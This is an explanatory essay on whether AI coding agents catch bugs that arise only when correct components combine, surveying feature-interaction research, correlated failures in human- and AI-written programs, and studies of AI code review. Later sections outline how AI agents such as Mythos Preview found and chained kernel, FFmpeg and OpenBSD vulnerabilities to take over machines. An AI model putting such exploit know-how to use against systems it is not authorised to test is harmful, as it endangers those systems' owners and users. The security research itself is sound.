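# Can AI coding agents detect bugs that emerge only from component interactions?

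## What a component-interaction bug is

An interaction bug is a software fault that appears only when separately built parts of a program run together, even though each part meets its own requirements. Telecommunications engineers, who have added features to computer-controlled telephone switches since the 1960s, call this the feature-interaction problem and have studied it since the 1980s. It has become pressing again because AI systems now write and review a great deal of code, often one change at a time.

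Hillel Wayne's *Feature Interaction Bugs* describes a case he found in a large technology product, retold as the story of a soup company's website. Users register with an email address and validate it by clicking a link the site emails them, which proves they control the address. Spammers start registering with disposable addresses, which certain domains give to anyone. The company therefore decides that nobody may validate an account with a disposable address, and its engineers enforce this rule by rejecting addresses from known disposable domains at registration. The company doesn't mind if users switch to a disposable address after validating a real one.

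The site also lets users change the address on their account after confirming the new one. Because the mail server sometimes loses messages, users can ask the site to resend the validation email.

It takes the company a year to discover that the spammers are back. Registration still rejects disposable addresses, so they have found another way in:

1. The spammer registers with an ordinary address, and the site sends a validation email to it.
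2. Without validating, the spammer changes the account's address to a disposable one.
3. The spammer clicks "resend", and the site sends a new validation email to the address now on file, the disposable one.
4. The spammer clicks the link, and the account is valid.

Removing either the change feature or the resend feature gets rid of the bug. Without the change feature, the address on file is always the one that passed the registration check, so resending is harmless. Without the resend feature, the only validation email goes to the ordinary address from step 1.

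Neither feature is at fault on its own. Registration works as intended, and the change feature is right to accept disposable addresses because the requirements allow a later switch to one. Engineers could add a second check at validation, but the same rule would then be in two places, and Wayne expects the two copies to become inconsistent. Every unit test (a test of one small piece of the program alone) passes. Adding the change feature broke an unwritten assumption that every address on file had passed the registration check. That assumption held while registration was the only way to set an address, so any code that sent a validation email to the address on file was safe.

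### The definition

Pamela Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (AT&T, 1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A system has the form B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the base, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever method combines them. A feature interaction is any way in which features modify or influence one another in defining what the whole system does. "Component" is broader and covers any separately built part, whether a function, module, service, feature or single code change.

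A more exact version comes from Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, a review of the telephone research. They point out that different developers usually add features at different times and test them in isolation. Their definition, common to a whole family of formal methods, asks what happens next. Suppose that feature F1 satisfies property P1, and feature F2 satisfies property P2:

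F1 ⊨ P1 and F2 ⊨ P2. Does F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ P1 ∧ P2?

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ⊕ means "running in one system with", and ∧ means "and". Two features interact if each meets its own specification when it runs alone on the base system, but the two running together do not meet both specifications.

The email bug has to be stated slightly differently because the rule it breaks belongs to neither feature. Let P be the rule that nobody validates with a disposable address, and let B be the site with only registration and validation. Then B ⊕ Change and B ⊕ Resend each satisfy P, but B ⊕ Change ⊕ Resend does not. P is a system-level property, meaning a rule about the behaviour of the whole system that no single component can guarantee.

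Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), allow for both properties of one feature and properties of a combination. They also require the set of interacting features to be minimal, so that removing any one of them makes the violation disappear. This excludes features that are running but play no part in the bug. If the soup site also had a newsletter, for example, it would be running while the spammer validated, but it would be excluded because removing it would not make the violation disappear.

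All of this depends on a specification, a precise statement of what a component or system must do. Apel and colleagues write that "talking about feature interactions without talking about specifications makes little sense." Some specifications are taken for granted, such as the requirement that a program should not crash, but others exist only if somebody writes them down. The rule about disposable addresses is one of these, because a spammer's validated account raises no error and corrupts no data. Once Wayne stated the rule formally, model checking (an automatic search of every state a model of the site can reach) found a violation.

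Researchers have not settled on a definition. *Foundations for Features* (2005), a short survey of the existing notions, says that a simple and precise one has proven difficult. Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues were still working on the terminology in March 2026, in a workshop talk titled "What is a Feature Interaction?" (*WIFI*, 2026). They start from a textbook definition, under which an interaction is emergent behaviour that one cannot easily deduce from the behaviour of the individual features. The word "easily" makes this definition depend on who is doing the deducing. A machine that has read the entire codebase can perhaps deduce behaviour that an engineer cannot, and the same bug would then no longer count as an interaction. A definition based on violated properties does not have this problem.

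The idea also applies outside telephone systems and outside software. One case in the Böhm talk concerns a baby-monitor app that places ordinary phone calls. It worked for months, until an automatic update to Skype made the phone ask before every call whether to use Skype, so the app presumably could no longer place calls unattended. In safety engineering, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that accidents can result from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed.

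### Good and bad interactions

An interaction is not necessarily a bug, as Zave insists. She complains that most of the literature assumes all interactions are bad. Her telephone and email examples show how much interactions differ.

One of them closely resembles the validation bug. Bob corresponds with Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his real address behind an anonymous one and forwards her messages to him. He goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. Alice's next message reaches his real mailbox, the autoresponder answers from that mailbox, and Alice learns who Bob is. The remailer and the autoresponder each worked correctly, but together they broke the rule that Alice must not learn Bob's identity. Apel and colleagues give a similar case with encryption and forwarding. A host receives an encrypted message, has no key for the next recipient, and forwards the message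 in plain text. Both outcomes are clearly wrong, and both cases have a correct alternative. The reply could go back through the remailer, and the host could refuse to forward the message.

The conflict between call forwarding and Do Not Disturb is harder to resolve. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, Carol has turned on Do Not Disturb, and Alice calls Bob. Zave counts it as a bad interaction if Carol's phone rings, which happens when Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. Wayne discusses nearly the same pair of features but leaves open what should happen. One requirement is that anyone who calls Bob reaches Carol, and the other is that the system drops calls to Carol. These requirements contradict each other for this call, so no program can satisfy both. Calder and colleagues give an even clearer example, in which a subscriber has barred outgoing calls to C and dials B, whose phone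 forwards to C when busy. Connecting the call defeats the barring, and refusing to connect it defeats the forwarding. Debugging can't resolve this conflict. Someone with authority over the requirements has to notice it and choose between them.

Engineers want some interactions. Telephone systems have many "busy treatments", features that determine what happens when the line is engaged, such as offering voice mail, forwarding the call, interrupting the conversation or trying again later. In Zave's example, each treatment has an action, a condition that enables it and a priority, and the system applies only the enabled treatment with the highest priority. When two are enabled, the lower-priority one does nothing, although by its own description it should act. This is a failure by the formal test above, since P1 no longer holds, but the designers intended it. The priority rule lets them add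 a new busy treatment without changing the old ones. Otherwise, they would have to change the old treatment's condition from "E1" to "E1 and not E2" whenever they added one with higher priority.

Another of her wanted interactions involves a physician who calls patients from home. One feature shows the patient the physician's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back, a second feature on the professional number finds the physician wherever he is. A tool that reported every interaction as a fault would also report this one.

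In some cases, the correct behaviour depends on facts outside the software. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is sitting at Carol's phone, a call to Alice should go through to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should not go through, because it would reach Bob's secretary, Carol, instead of Alice. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases.

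Finding interactions and judging them are separate jobs, and judging them requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. Zave names two kinds of interaction that are always bad, those that produce an inconsistency and those that violate a well-established global principle. She adds that telecommunications has few such principles. This makes judging interactions harder to automate, because a checker would need those principles to check behaviour against.

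### Bugs that merely span several files

Interaction bugs are easy to define too broadly. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a study of AI code review, separates "interface, integration, and system bugs" from plain coding errors. This group includes emergent behaviour from module interactions, but also mishandled protocols and misunderstood hardware. A module that mishandles a protocol fails its own requirement, so this is an ordinary bug, however many files an engineer must open to see it.

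A bug that appears only when components are combined is not necessarily an interaction bug. Böhm and colleagues show a small graph program with options for directed and weighted edges. With both options on, the program compiles but fails a test that compares an edge with itself. The cause is a mistake in the base code, which compares the second endpoint of one edge with the first endpoint of the other, and the talk classes the case as no interaction.

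Garvin and Cohen (2011), in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, examined hundreds of reported faults in two open-source systems and found 28 that looked like interaction faults, but only three came from features interacting. Testers could have found the other 25 without testing combinations, although varying the settings made those faults easier to expose. Two systems are a small sample, but the result is reason to distrust any count of interaction faults based on appearances.

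### Coding agents and code review

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Current examples include Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover bugs in web applications, reports that these agents can build interactive software from short requests.

Developers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another (GitHub, *About pull requests*). Reviewers comment on the diff, the list of changed lines. A review agent is a coding agent that looks for faults in the proposed change. In the benchmark from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the codebase, the pull request's title and description, and the diff, and it writes a list of findings ranked by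 severity. In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision.

Yang and colleagues separate bugs that are visible in the diff from bugs that can be confirmed only by using project knowledge, reading other files or running the program. This distinction is different from the one between ordinary and interaction bugs. For example, new code that passes metres to an existing function expecting feet may look fine in the diff, but it is still an ordinary mistake in the new code. Scores on the second group are therefore only indirect evidence about interaction bugs.

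When two developers or agents change the same code at the same time, version-control software can combine their work automatically as long as the edited lines don't overlap. This is called a clean merge, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined code works. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that stores prices. One agent adds a cache, a quick-access copy of recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear the old copy whenever a price changes. Another agent, unaware of the cache, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. The two changes merge cleanly, but when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service keeps returning 100 because the old copy is still in the cache.

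Xia and colleagues turn the definition into an automated check. They run the same tests on each of two changes alone and on both together, and count a test only if it passes with each change alone but fails with both. This rules out most bugs that only look like interaction bugs, including the faulty edge comparison, which fails whether or not the options are on. But the method can only find bugs that an existing test exposes. On the soup company's site, it would have found nothing unless someone had already written a test that registers, changes the address, asks for a new email and validates, in that order.

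Some people expect coding agents to keep missing interaction bugs, because agents write and review code one piece at a time and no single piece contains the fault. Others think agents miss these bugs only because they have too little information about the rest of the system and spend too little effort exploring it, and that developers can fix both problems. Still others would use a tool, rather than human or AI reviewers, to check the combined system against properties that someone has stated in advance.

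## The case that AI agents will keep missing these bugs

On the pessimistic view, coding agents miss interaction bugs because of how they work, so greater skill at writing code won't cure the problem. The parts of the argument come from different writers and fit together as follows:

1. Correct parts do not guarantee a correct whole, so no amount of checking the parts one at a time is enough.
2. Agents check the parts one at a time. They work from a diff, a limited portion of the codebase and the tests for their own task.
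3. There is often no test oracle. The system appears to work, and nobody has written down the rule it breaks.
4. When AI both writes and reviews the code, author and reviewer may share the same wrong assumption, and then the review finds nothing.

Agents will therefore go on approving changes that break the system as a whole.

### Correct parts, incorrect whole

"Global correctness does not follow from local correctness," Wayne writes. He reasons that code that is safe when a program reaches it by one route may be unsafe when the program reaches it by another. The soup company's validation email, for instance, is safe to send straight after registration but not after a change of address.

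A unit test can show that registration rejects one disposable address. An end-to-end test, which operates the whole site as a user would, can show that one series of clicks ends properly. Neither can show that no series of clicks ever validates a disposable address, which is what the company needs to know. Wayne allows one big exception, which is that a database can enforce some rules on all the data it holds, though this doesn't work for every rule or across several databases.

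This premise is a point of logic, and the soup site is enough to prove it, but it only covers checks on separate parts. An agent that reads the registration, change and resend code together and follows an address through all three is no longer checking locally. People can do this too. Wayne thinks there is a good chance that someone would have noticed the bug if the company had listed all its requirements at the start. A conclusion about agents requires evidence about what they actually examine.

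### What agents examine

Wayne says people test locally because small pieces are easier to reason about and their failures are easier to trace. Divided responsibility makes this worse. He borrows the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's term "boundary error" for cases where two groups each assume the other is handling the integration, so nobody does.

Coding agents with separate tasks could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one agent writes an order service that repeats a payment request whenever it gets no answer, assuming the payment service ignores duplicates. Another agent writes the payment service to charge the card for every request, assuming each one arrives only once. Both services pass their own tests. On a slow network the customer pays twice, and neither agent was told to prevent that.

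Some evidence suggests that agents struggle to keep track of a whole codebase. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, using the versions available in November 2025. The agents made more mistakes as the number of files grew, and they sometimes failed to apply a change to every component when reorganising code. However, DAPLab gives no failure rates, many of its examples are ordinary bugs rather than interaction bugs, and the versions it tested are now a year old.

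An agent can read code beyond the diff. The review agents that Yang and colleagues tested received the whole codebase as well as the diff. How much an agent reads depends on what developers give it, how they instruct it and what they will pay for, all of which can change.

### The missing test oracle

An agent that examines the whole system still has to recognise a wrong result. For example, an agent asked to write tests for the soup company's resend button might read the code, find that the email goes to the address on file, and write a test that changes the address, clicks "resend" and expects an email at the new address. The test would pass, and the test suite would then include part of the spammers' route as expected behaviour. If an engineer later closed that route, the test would fail.

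Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a language model writes tests that enforce a bug, using bugs simpler than those that emerge from component interactions. A regression test records a program's current behavior so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. The researchers took 145 pull requests from three open-source Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. They had a language model write regression tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault.

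Even those few fault-revealing tests would be lost in practice. They have to fail on the faulty code, and existing tools revise a failing test until it passes or else discard it. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests only to count them. Of the tests that enforced faults, 83% to 91% still did so after several later changes to the project. Each planted fault was a small change to a single function, so the experiment provides little evidence about interactions. It does show that when the code is the only description of what it should do, tools can produce tests that enforce its faults.

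Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that a reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself. He planted one bug in each of five Python functions and had Claude review them. Claude found textbook bugs, such as off-by-one errors, every time. A second set of bugs violated industry conventions. One function interpolated interest rates linearly, whereas the bond market's convention uses logarithms. Claude missed this in all five runs and instead raised an irrelevant concern about sorting.

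In the first attempt at that experiment, the descriptions attached to the functions accidentally stated the conventions, so the reviewer only had to compare each description with the code. Zietsman had to remove them to make the test fair. His samples are far too small to give reliable rates, but the accident illustrates how one written sentence can supply the missing test oracle.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested five language models on 10 real bugs from a Java library. The models received a plain-language requirement and no code, and wrote checks for the correct result. Their checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the existing program. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its fix, so they already knew which rule mattered. With an interaction bug, somebody first has to realise that a rule is needed.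 Wayne says this step "is where all the trouble lies" when requirements conflict.

### Shared mistakes of author and reviewer

A second check is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose an author makes a certain kind of mistake in 10% of changes, and a reviewer overlooks 10% of mistakes. If their errors are independent, 1% of changes go out with the mistake. If the reviewer overlooks exactly the mistakes the author makes, 10% do, the same as with no review. At the soup company, whoever wrote the resend feature could have assumed that every address on file had passed the registration check, and a reviewer who assumed the same would approve the feature.

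Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 random tests, all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time.

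To work out how often programs should fail together by chance, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The probability that none fails on a given input is P₀, and the probability that exactly one fails is P₁:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

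Some of the shared mistakes were simple. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by computing the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make the same mistakes on those parts. They did not think the specification was to blame.

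Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the technique may work, but less well than it would if the versions failed independently. They also pointed out that their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components, which they had not tested.

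In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the same specification and again ran a million inputs, on 48 programs written by five agent systems with various models in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failures came from conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

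Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from tests of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. On average, 66% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance predicts. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

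*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice questions instead of code. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models. By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. The two studies measure different things, so it is unclear whether models will get better at catching one another's mistakes as they improve.

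### Does a second review catch them?

All of these studies compare programs or answers that models produced separately. A model reviewing finished code is doing a different task, and may notice a mistake that it would have made if it had written the code itself. Experiments on review have had more mixed results.

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in the old version and 2.5 in the new one, so code that looks the same can behave differently. They then asked each model whether its own conversion preserved the behaviour, without telling it who had written the code. The models approved 83 of the 262 conversions that had changed the behaviour in this subtle way, or 32%. Several models approved none of their own faulty conversions, while one approved all of them. In one answer, that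 model correctly explained that division differs between the versions, then concluded that the behaviour was the same because the code used the same division sign. Most of these models are now old, and the wide spread in results suggests that language models don't inevitably miss their own mistakes.

Same-model review can work well. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 116 contest problems with reviewers that could not run the code. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems alone, 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts, and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them instead. Claude solved 91.4% alone. Its own review left that rate unchanged, fixing three solutions and breaking three, while GPT-5.5's review lowered it to 82.8%. Switching to the other model as reviewer improved GPT-5.5's results but worsened Claude's, so the reviewer's strength seems to matter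 more than whether it wrote the draft.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had the same difficulty separating independence from ability. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude. A review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song's records of the Claude reviews lack the raw output, so nobody can fully verify them.

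Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents supersede human inspection, concedes that a model family may overlook the flaws it tends to produce. It recommends review by several agents, potentially running different models. In Zietsman's last experiment, one planted bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft. Claude, Codex and Amazon Q missed it in every run, while Gemini caught it in every run. All four missed a bug involving the rule on which medical codes may serve as a main diagnosis. A second model helps if it knows the rule, but a company's private rules may be unknown to every model.

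AI review of AI-written code is common, though estimates of how common vary widely. Kerner (2026), in the VentureBeat article *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a media company for the software industry, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

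AI review of agent-written code looks rarer on public GitHub projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these pull requests, and a different product reviewed another 45,269. These are minimum counts, and one product may use several models. Recorded reviews of agent-written changes often involve no human. In the sample behind *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents alone reviewed 58% of the agent-written changes that had a recorded review.

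Human oversight remains widespread, but it may not help much with interaction bugs. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider architecture. In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which catches false alarms but not the bugs the AI missed.

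### Whether the conclusion follows

Each obstacle is enough on its own to make an agent miss an interaction bug. An agent that checks only its own part can miss the bug even if somebody has written the rule down, and an agent that reads everything can miss it if the rule was never written down. But each obstacle can be more or less severe, and developers can work on both. The evidence makes it likely that agents will miss many interaction bugs under present working habits, but it doesn't show that they must.

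Suppose a capable model from another company reviews the soup site's change feature with access to the whole codebase. It finds the check on disposable addresses at registration, which suggests that the company behind the site has some rule about them, and it traces how a disposable address could end up on a validated account. But it can't determine the rule from the code. The change feature is wrong if the company wants no disposable addresses at all, but if the company only objects to them at validation, the feature is fine and the problem comes from combining it with resend. A good human reviewer would ask the company which it meant, and the argument doesn't rule out an agent doing the same.

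## The case that agents only lack information and effort

Optimists argue that an agent that misses an interaction bug has usually seen too little of the system or stopped searching too soon. If so, developers can fix the problem by giving agents wider access, more computing time and better models. Optimists compare agents with human reviewers, who can overlook such bugs for decades. They can also point out that review agents improved during 2026, and that agents working separately do better when developers show them each other's changes.

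David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails and is chief technology officer of the software company 37signals, thinks AI is now better than almost any human at combining small vulnerabilities into a serious attack. In an August 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DHH*), he says that many security holes come from "stringing combo moves together". A small vulnerability may matter little by itself, but an attacker who combines it with four others can run commands on someone else's computer. Hansson also thinks critics overrate human code, which he calls awful at many great companies.

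In February, agent-written changes to his company's product Basecamp 5 damaged its architecture once combined, but he says "things are quite different now". With the models released over the summer, he no longer feels he has to choose the approach or check most of the code himself. His account suggests that better models will find interaction bugs, though he doesn't say so outright. This is only one programmer's experience with his own software, and he still reads the critical parts line by line.

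In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues that models have already learned how the subsystems of Linux connect, along with every documented class of bug. In his view, this makes finding a vulnerability a search problem, which suits agents because they never get bored.

Optimists see working from a diff as a default that developers can change. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes agents that start from particular files, and Mozilla plans to have them scan code changes too. Claude Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing.

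An agent that starts from one file can still examine the rest of the project. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the model at Anthropic in which each agent started from a different file so that the agents wouldn't all find the same bug. Every agent had the whole project's source code and could run the program. A typical agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this until it had a working demonstration or gave up.

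Letting agents run the program made a large difference at Mozilla. Its earlier experiments used models such as GPT-4 to read code without running it and produced too many false alarms to be practical. Agents that could write and run their own tests discarded suspected bugs they couldn't reproduce.

### Flaws that span several components

The closest match to an interaction bug is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the flaw to changes that developers made over six years.

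Linux keeps recently read files in memory, and all programs on the machine share these cached copies. In 2011, developers added an encryption routine that used its caller's output memory as scratch space. This did no harm because only the kernel's own networking code called the routine. In 2015, ordinary programs gained access to it through an interface that could pass along a file's cached copy without duplicating the data. A rewrite that year made the routine put some scratch data just past the end of the output area. This was still harmless because the interface kept input and output in separate memory and used the cached copy only as input.

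Then, in 2017, an optimisation combined input and output in one list. This placed part of the cached file directly after the output area, where the routine wrote its scratch data. A user with permission only to read a file could therefore alter the cached copy that every other program used, and take over the machine.

Im calls each change "reasonable in isolation", and nobody connected them for nearly a decade. The fix undid the 2017 optimisation. A kernel developer notes on a mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026) that removing the direct passing of cached data would also have prevented the flaw. The encryption routine wrote outside its output area, which no other standard routine of its type did, so one could still blame it alone, although according to Im no documentation told its developers to stay inside that area.

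An AI tool called Xint Code found Copy Fail in about an hour while scanning the kernel's encryption code. Its instructions included an observation by a researcher, Taeyang Lee, that ordinary programs could feed cached files into that code. Xint, which makes the tool, calls the discovery "AI-assisted". One could argue that the agent lacked only this one sentence of information, but also that the sentence described half of the interaction, and probably the half that was hardest to think of. Im reports no scan without the hint, so it isn't clear how much the tool depended on it.

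Mythos Preview found other old flaws when asked only to look for vulnerabilities. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. In 2003, its developers chose a marker for "no slice" that the table stores as 65,535. The slice counter has no upper limit, but real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so their slices never reached that number.

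A 2010 reorganisation of the code turned this choice into a vulnerability. If someone builds a video with enough slices in one frame, the decoder treats an empty position as part of the current slice and writes outside its memory. Human reviewers missed the bug for 16 years, and so did fuzzing, which runs a program on millions of random inputs to find crashes.

The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code that handles acknowledgements of network data checked where an acknowledged range ended but not where it began. This was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the start of the range was both below one limit and above a higher limit. Because the code didn't check the start, an attacker could meet this seemingly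 impossible condition by sending a value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and both comparisons came out true.

In the OpenBSD case, an agent worked out that two apparently harmless errors were dangerous together. This isn't strictly an interaction bug, because both errors were in the code for one network feature and each was a mistake on its own. Mozilla describes one of the Firefox bugs, by contrast, as a 15-year-old flaw that depends on edge cases "across distant parts of the browser", including its limits on nested calls and its system for reclaiming unused memory.

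Agents also combine flaws when they build attacks. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview chained two to four Linux vulnerabilities to gain full control of a machine. For instance, Linux randomises where it keeps things in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory can use a second flaw that reveals memory contents to find out where to write. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The parts of these chains are already faulty, whereas the parts of an interaction bug each meet their requirements, but in both cases the agent has to work out what several parts do together.

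Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, provides weaker evidence. In 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify a critical flaw in the SQLite database that attackers were about to use. Techzine reports that years of fuzzing and manual inspection had missed the flaw. However, the cause was integer overflow, an ordinary programming error, so the case shows persistence more than an ability to find bugs that arise from component interactions.

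The other programme is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed its August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The 48 scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most planted by the organisers. The systems searched a whole codebase in 16 projects and examined a code change in the other 32. In those 32, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a study of automatic repair, the flaw had to appear only after the change but didn't have to be in the changed lines. For example, a change could switch on a feature that exposed an old flaw elsewhere.

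That task closely resembles finding an interaction bug, but the results are weak evidence of what language models can do alone, because the systems also used fuzzing. The team with the second-highest score for finding vulnerabilities relied mainly on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only for supporting tasks.

These successes show that agents can find flaws that span several parts of a program, but not how often agents miss them, because an audit of real software lists only what the agents found. The method can also make agents miss bugs. Carlini and colleagues had a model rank files by how likely they were to contain bugs, then started at the top. If every file involved in an interaction bug looks harmless, those files could end up near the bottom of the list.

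### Better models or more searching?

Hansson credits better models for the discoveries. If greater effort explains them instead, developers could have made many of them earlier with the models they had. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tries to separate the two explanations in its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

Epoch found a clear jump in the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

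The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Epoch also cites a startup's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

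In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding issues than earlier tools. But those tools had already scanned curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

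If extra spending explains most of the increase, that supports the claim that agents lacked effort and weakens the expectation that each new model will find many more bugs. Epoch's figures include vulnerabilities of every kind, so they can't show how many spanned several components.

The effort is also expensive. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD and roughly $10,000 on several hundred over FFmpeg. These sums are small for an operating system that many companies rely on, but few would spend as much on every routine website change. People also have to handle the results. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that the benefits may depend on how well humans direct the models and validate their findings.

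### Flaws that announce themselves

The main objection to relying on the security record is that a security flaw usually provides its own test oracle, such as a crash or unauthorized access, while a broken business rule may produce no such signal.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter, and they built more than 40 distinct attacks. He argues that spending more on AI can replace human labour on a task, provided the agent can search for solutions on its own and has a fast, accurate way to check them without a human. He calls building attacks "the ideal case" because it is easy to check whether an attack lets you do something forbidden.

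Most of the audits had a similar check. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because the tool AddressSanitizer detects them almost perfectly. All 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real. Mozilla rates bugs as highly severe based on predictable crash symptoms. In the DARPA competition, a system proved a bug was real by supplying an input that made the program crash or otherwise run abnormally.

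None of these checks would detect the soup company's bug, which raises no error however long an agent explores the site.

Carlini and colleagues partly answer this by testing Mythos Preview on logic bugs, in which the code runs smoothly but doesn't do what its specification or security model requires. They concede that their near-perfect check doesn't work for these bugs, but report that the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For example, it recognises that a login function should admit only authorised users. The model found several ways to bypass logins completely. Anthropic published no details because developers hadn't yet fixed the flaws. It also gave no error rate for logic bugs, which makes "reliably" hard to assess.

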